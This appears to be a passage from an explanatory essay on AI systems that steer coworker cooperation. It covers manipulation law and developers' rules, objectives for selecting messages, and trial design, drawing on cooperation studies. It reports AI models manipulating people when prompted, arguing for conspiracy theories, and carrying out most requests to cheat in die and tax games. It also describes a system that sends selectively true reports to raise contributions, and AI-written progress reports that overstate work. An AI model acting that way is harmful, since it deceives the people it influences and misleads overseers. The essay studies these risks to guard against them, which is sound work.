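Most of the questionable messages to Omar would probably be legal under these bans. Losing an afternoon is hardly significant harm, and agreeableness is not among the vulnerabilities the Act lists. The case would be different if the system learned that he was in debt and used his fear of dismissal to get him to work unpaid evenings for months. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harmful outcomes from the harm of undermining someone's reasoning, which occurs whatever the outcome. Article 5 mainly concerns outcomes,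 so a designer who wants to avoid undermining people's reasoning has to do more than the law requires.

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and this ban took effect on the same date. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and movements. Under the guidelines, the ban covers a system that watches Omar's face to see whether he is angry, but not one that analyses the tone of his emails. A system that estimates whether he sees a conflict of interests is harder to classify, because seeing one is a judgement, not an emotion. If the system bases its estimate on anger it detects in his voice, it is probably doing what the Act forbids, but it can avoid this problem by asking him whether he sees a conflict.

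The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But the provider doesn't have to say who set the system's goal or why the system chose a particular message. Omar's employer could satisfy this duty by labelling the system as AI and still fail the purpose check.

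### What AI developers' rules add

Some developers' rules are closer to the five checks than the law is. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. A warning sign of manipulation is influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing, or that people would be upset to discover. This is close to asking whether a message would still work if people knew its purpose.

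The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid models from steering users to advance the models' own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selective emphasis. A model that followed this rule would not decide on its own to send Omar the selective report. An agenda that comes from the employer is a harder case. The constitution is clearer here, because it forbids companies that build on Claude from using the model to manipulate their users against those users' interests.

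Such rules describe what developers want their models to do, but the models don't always do it. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people when prompted to. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, several leading models argued for conspiracy theories, while GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. A designer should therefore test the model they plan to use with the employer's actual instructions. A model also can't always detect a misleading omission. If the employer's software leaves out the fact that a client may call Ruth away, the model can't tell that the selective report is misleading and will send it.

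### Whether tailoring a message is itself manipulation

A critic could accept all five checks and still object to the whole design, because the system uses a model of Omar to predict how he would respond to each possible message and sends the one most likely to make him contribute. Even if the message is true, the system treats his reasons as a means of getting that result. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes a manipulator in much the same way, as someone for whom a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Carroll and colleagues mention some strict definitions under which all intentional influence on people is manipulation.

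Those definitions cover too much. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless unless it influences what pupils believe. A good teacher also needs to know what each pupil has misunderstood. People can even ask to be influenced, as when someone wants a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

The fact that every message influences people somehow is a weaker defence for having the system choose the most effective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

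The philosopher Shlomo Cohen replies instead that much manipulation is harmless. By his broad definition, people manipulate each other whenever they calm someone's insecurities or smooth over an awkward moment, and cooperation depends on it. This is a fair point about colleagues, who know each other and can respond in kind, but it is less reassuring when applied to a system that keeps records on everyone and works for the manager.

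The critic is right that the checks don't make it safe to search for the most effective message. Suppose there are six relevant facts about the proposal, three in favour of joining and three against, and the system may mention any three. That gives it 20 possible selections, all of them true. If it tries to maximise contributions, it will tend to choose the three facts in favour. A reviewer may catch this once, but the system will keep finding selections that are harder to catch.

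The better remedy is to change the system's objective. It can choose the message that brings Omar's beliefs closest to the facts, without using its prediction of whether he will contribute. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Ruth will be there if he comes, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

| What the system does | Omar's estimate afterwards | Error | Does he contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
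| Says nothing | 30% | 30 points | No |
| Gives the full report | 60% | None | No |
| Gives the selective report | 95% | 35 points | Yes |

A system that maximises contributions sends the selective report, while one that minimises Omar's error sends the full report, and would send nothing rather than the selective one. The second system still needs a model of Omar, but uses it to find out what he has misunderstood. This fits an account by the philosopher Michael Klenk, in which manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. The account suits AI systems because it doesn't require a program to have intentions like a person's, and it makes the designer responsible for building in that care.

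This remedy still requires somebody to decide which beliefs matter. A system that corrected only the mistakes that keep people from contributing would be biased even if every correction were accurate, so the system should also tell Omar when he is too optimistic about a colleague.

Some tailoring has nothing to do with beliefs, such as choosing a time of day when Omar tends to say yes. The system needs his permission for this, and it should tell him plainly what information it would use and why. Permission means little if he is afraid to refuse, so his manager shouldn't be able to see his answer, and the system should work acceptably for people who refuse.

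## Testing whether the system helped

If contributions to joint proposals rise after Ruth and Omar's manager installs the system, the system may not be the cause, even if every message it sends is true and fair. Managers are most likely to install it after an unusually bad month, and contributions tend to return to normal after such a month anyway. A before-and-after comparison can also miss a real benefit. Cooperation often declines from round to round in public goods games, so a system that kept contributions steady would have helped, even though the comparison would show no change.

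### What to compare and measure

The organisation therefore needs some teams to work without the system during the same weeks, and it should choose those teams at random. People who refuse to use the system should stay in their team's results. Otherwise the organisation would be comparing its most willing staff with everybody else.

A third group of teams should get a simple rule instead. Before each joint task, they could all receive the same short note asking both colleagues for their plans and explaining that an incomplete proposal earns nothing. In the planner experiments, simple rules did about as well as the trained programs they replaced. If the note helps Ruth and Omar as much as the system does, the office has no reason to keep a model of what they believe.

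The contribution rate can't be the only outcome measured, for the same reasons that it is a poor objective. The organisation should record what each person gains, minus the time they spend answering the system's questions, and report the lowest gain as well as the average. It should also record the effect on outsiders.

People should fill in the short questionnaire on perceived interdependence before and after the trial. Their ratings should move closer to the facts of the task, which doesn't always mean that perceived conflict should fall. If Ruth's gain really is Omar's loss, a system that lowers his rating of the conflict has misled him.

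At the end of the trial, the organisation should show participants which messages the system sent them, why it chose those messages and who set its goal, then ask whether they approve. People who did well may approve of almost anything, so the organisation should also ask all participants before the trial what kinds of influence they would accept.

### Counting who builds on whose work

Two partners can get a good joint result by working together or by one working around the other, so the result alone doesn't show which happened. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell. It describes each action by the conditions it requires and the effects it has. Two actions by different partners are interdependent if the first has an effect that the second requires, as when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up.

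An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. The object must end up in the finished product, so the onion has to go into a soup. The object also can't return to a cook who has already held it in the same state, so passing an onion back and forth isn't constructive.

Biswas and colleagues tested four programs that play *Overcooked*, the cooking game described earlier. Developers had trained each program with many simulated partners to get the highest team score. The tests used one kitchen where neither player could make soup alone and another where either player could, though passing onions across a counter was more efficient.

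In the second kitchen, a high score was weak evidence of cooperation. Two programs each scored 120 when paired with a copy of themselves, but one pair averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other 1.8. In a study with 36 students, the correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation and 0.19 in the one that didn't.

The same records show how often the students offered to cooperate and how often the programs responded. Where cooperation was optional, the students started 52 to 67 per cent of the possible exchanges, for instance by leaving an onion on the counter. The programs failed to take up 70 to 98 per cent of these offers. Where the kitchen required cooperation, they still failed to take up 37 to 41 per cent. A person who scores well with such a program has probably done most of the adapting.

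When Biswas and colleagues rewarded three of the programs for constructive interdependence as well as for the score, interdependence rose during training and the scores stayed about the same. The count of constructive interdependence could still be a bad target in an office, because a program could raise it through needless handovers, as long as everything it handed over ended up in the final product.

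For the proposal, the office could count how often Omar uses something Ruth has produced, such as a list of staff costs that goes into his budget and then into the submitted version. It should count their exchanges with each other separately from their exchanges with an AI co-author. If exchanges with the AI rise while those between colleagues fall, the AI is replacing a colleague, even if the proposals improve.

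### Asking people about their partner

Records can't show whether a partner seemed reliable or easy to understand. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to measure this. It draws on a theory of joint activity in which a good partner makes its intentions clear, reports its progress, knows its limits and responds to guidance, among other things. After a task, people rate 14 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Each statement begins "I had the feeling that", and they include:

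- "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve"
- "the agent knew enough of my goals to collaborate with me"
- "the way in which the agent proceeded could be influenced by me"
- "the agent was dependable"

A second version asks about a person instead of an agent, so Ruth and Omar could rate each other as well as the system.

Attig and colleagues tested the scale with 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on their partner's hints. They rated human partners 4.1 on average, a program with rules derived from human play 3.7, and a program trained by reinforcement learning 2.4. Just before rating each partner, the students found out whether it was human, so a dislike of machines may partly explain the gap between 4.1 and 3.7, but it can't explain the much larger gap between the two programs.

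The other studies covered 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot and 133 Tesla drivers who used a trip planner. In all three settings, people answered the 14 statements very consistently. But their scores also correlated with how competent the partner seemed (0.74 on average), so a high score may reflect little more than how capable people found their partner. Attig and colleagues have not yet linked the scores to objective measures of success.

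Attig and colleagues dropped a fifteenth statement, which said that the partner could tell when the two of them approached the goal differently. Participants were less confident about answering it, and their answers fitted poorly with those to the other statements. But it is the statement closest to Omar's problem, so an office that uses the scale should ask about such differences separately.

Records of the work are a better guide to who adapted to whom than people's ratings of themselves. In a companion questionnaire, the Hanabi players rated their own contribution and support at 4.5 to 4.7 on average, whichever partner they had.

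### What happens after the switch-off

Some harms appear only when people have to manage without the system. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had 300 people drive small robotic cars over the internet. Two drivers approached each other on a single road ten times. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75 per cent, and slower drivers earned less, so each wanted the other to give way, as in the game of Chicken. The fair solution was to take turns giving way.

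Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped them once before a collision. Others had automatic steering, which swerved them at the last moment. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
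| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers more time to decide and left the decision to them. Automatic steering removed most of the danger of a head-on crash, so drivers sped straight ahead and let the cars swerve. Among pairs who could send messages, those with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without assistance, so a short test of earnings would have favoured automatic steering. The loss of reciprocity more clearly reduced earnings for pairs with both kinds of assistance, because they could have earned the most by taking turns but rarely did.

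In a further experiment, 15 pairs used automatic steering for five rounds and then drove without it for five. They did not give way significantly more often after it was switched off, but pairs who got the steering halfway through changed their behaviour quickly. Five rounds are too few to establish how long the effect lasts, but Yasseri and colleagues point out that measuring only immediate task performance would have missed it.

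The setting was artificial, but a realistic one may not stop automatic steering from making people more self-interested. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) found that real-world contexts made people communicate and reciprocate more, but that the effect of automatic steering outweighed this.

These results are also evidence against testing the system in a small office by turning it on one month and off the next and comparing the same people. The 15 pairs who lost their automatic steering seldom gave way in either half, so such a comparison would have suggested that the steering made little difference. The office needs to include teams that have never had the system in its comparison.

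### People who don't use the system

Even those teams may change their behaviour if they know that others have it. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested this at the University of Bonn in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, using the four-person public goods game described earlier. They told 81 people that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI, and another 80 that they were not allowed to use it themselves but some of the others might be using it.

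| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed, out of 20 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Tokens people thought others would consider appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Closeness to the others, from 1 to 11 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Hours of effort in a second game | 12.6 | 10.4 |

Contributions fell by 22 per cent. The evidence is not strong, since the drop was barely significant on a one-sided test and each person played only once. The share of conditional cooperators did not fall, so people seem to have changed their view of the group more than their willingness to reciprocate.

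The second game is closer to Ruth and Omar's Stag Hunt. Each hour of effort cost a player 1, and everyone received 1.6 for each hour that the least active member put in. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that possible AI use would raise effort here, because an AI adviser might recognise that everyone does best when they all work hard. Effort fell instead, perhaps because people no longer knew what advice their partners were getting.

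*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak and others, 2025) reports another experiment, which found no such harm from uncertainty. Payoffs were about the same when people knew they were dealing with a human as when they didn't know whether an AI had taken over the decision. The two experiments used different games and involved AI in different ways, so an office can't assume it would get either result.

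If the Bonn result does apply, it could make a useless system look effective. Suppose people with the system keep contributing 9.53 tokens, while the comparison group hears about it and drops to 7.39. The system would then appear to raise contributions by 29 per cent. The office should therefore choose comparison teams that have little contact with the users, and record everyone's contributions before it announces the trial.

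### What people ask AI to do for them

Delegating work to AI can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher reported numbers. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it. The table shows how many chose honest reporting.

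| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Did it themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to state the cheating explicitly. The last figure may overstate the problem somewhat, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as dishonest.

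Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language. In the die game, they found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Across the die game and a tax game, humans carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions that asked for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating the most. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so an office should repeat the test with the model it uses.

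These tasks had no partner to cooperate with, and delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports the opposite effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But in an office, a manager who sets the system to "increase contributions" is using something very like the dial. Omar could also ask an assistant to write a progress report that makes his afternoon's work look as good as possible, so the trial should check a sample of such reports against the document's editing history.

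### Testing on simulated people

Simulated people would be cheaper to test and nobody could harm them, but they can favour the wrong system. Biswas and colleagues also tried their four programs with computer models of human players. These are the scores in the kitchen where cooperation was optional:

| Program | With simulated people | With real people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 41 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 |
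| COLE | 100 | 76 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 |

COLE ranked first with real people but joint last with simulated ones. The simulations also overestimated cooperation. In the kitchen that required it, they produced roughly three times as many constructive interdependencies as play with real people. Most of the students had never played the game, which may explain part of the gap, but new staff won't be experts either.

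Language models can imitate people without any data from the task, so researchers may be tempted to use them in place of participants in public goods games. Atella-Suri and Kube asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast for advice on their game 100 times each. Treating that advice as the behaviour of simulated players gives a rough idea of the risk of replacing participants with models.

| | People in the no-AI group | ChatGPT | Gemini |
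|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, in tokens | 9.5 | At most 1 | About 11 |
| Give nothing whatever others give | 12% | 86% | 43% |
| Give more when others do | 73% | At most 14% | 54% |

Gemini's average is close to the human one, but it advised contributing 0 tokens in 43 runs and all 20 in 54. A planner tuned to such players would be prepared for people who give everything or nothing, when most of the people it met would be conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. Judging by ChatGPT's advice, the group would have seemed to have no hope of cooperating.

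A model told to imitate ordinary people might predict their behavior better than a model asked for advice. Atella-Suri and Kube cite research by Capraro and others (2025), in which advanced models reproduced the general patterns of how people treat others but overestimated altruism. So models may give advice that is too selfish and still predict more generosity than people show. The imitation players in the common-pool experiments did better, but they had learned from human games with the same rules. Without such data, simulated people can help find faults in a system before a trial but can't replace the trial.

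### A trial for Ruth and Omar's office

Suppose a large organisation has many pairs like Ruth and Omar. It assigns each pair at random to work as before, to receive the standard note, or to use the full system. It observes everyone for four weeks before announcing the trial, runs the system and the note for eight weeks, then withdraws both and observes everyone for another four weeks.

The trial needs more people than most offices have. Suppose both colleagues contribute to 50 per cent of joint tasks without help, and the organisation wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent. At the usual significance level, it needs about 170 independent tasks in each group. If each pair completes four tasks, and results within a pair correlate at 0.3, that means about 80 pairs in each group. It needs even more pairs if it assigns each department to a single group to stop news of the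 system from spreading. A smaller office can still look for serious harm, but finding no clear difference would not prove that the system is safe.

The records for every pair show the same things, including who contributed, who used whose work, what each person gained, and how long they spent on it. People would have to estimate what each task was worth to them. They also complete the questionnaire on perceived interdependence before the trial, at the end of the eight weeks, and after the switch-off. At the last two points, they also rate their colleague on the Perceived Cooperativity Scale.

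The results below are invented and use the Stag Hunt payoffs. In the first two groups, the two colleagues are equally likely to be the one who contributes alone. In the third group, the one who contributes alone is always the colleague who finds it harder to refuse.

| | No system | Standard note | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| Only one contributes | 10% | 10% | 30% |
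| Neither contributes | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Contribution rate | 55% | 70% | 75% |
| Average gain of the two colleagues | 3.35 and 3.35 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 2.7 and 3.6 |

The full system fails even though it has the highest contribution rate and raises the share of tasks to which both people contribute. The pair's joint gain falls from 6.7 to 6.3, and the colleague who can't easily refuse bears the whole loss.

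The organisation should write down before the trial what would count as failure, however much contributions rise:

- Either colleague gains less on average than people without the system.
- Outsiders lose more than the pair gains.
- After the switch-off, pairs contribute less often than pairs who never had the system.
- People come to see less conflict in tasks where their interests really do conflict.
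- Progress reports claim more work than the editing history supports.
- More than an agreed share of people say they would have refused the system's influence if they had known how it worked.

The organisation should set that last share with the staff, and collect the answers so that no manager can see who gave them. If the system avoids all these failures but does no better than the standard note, the office should keep using the note.
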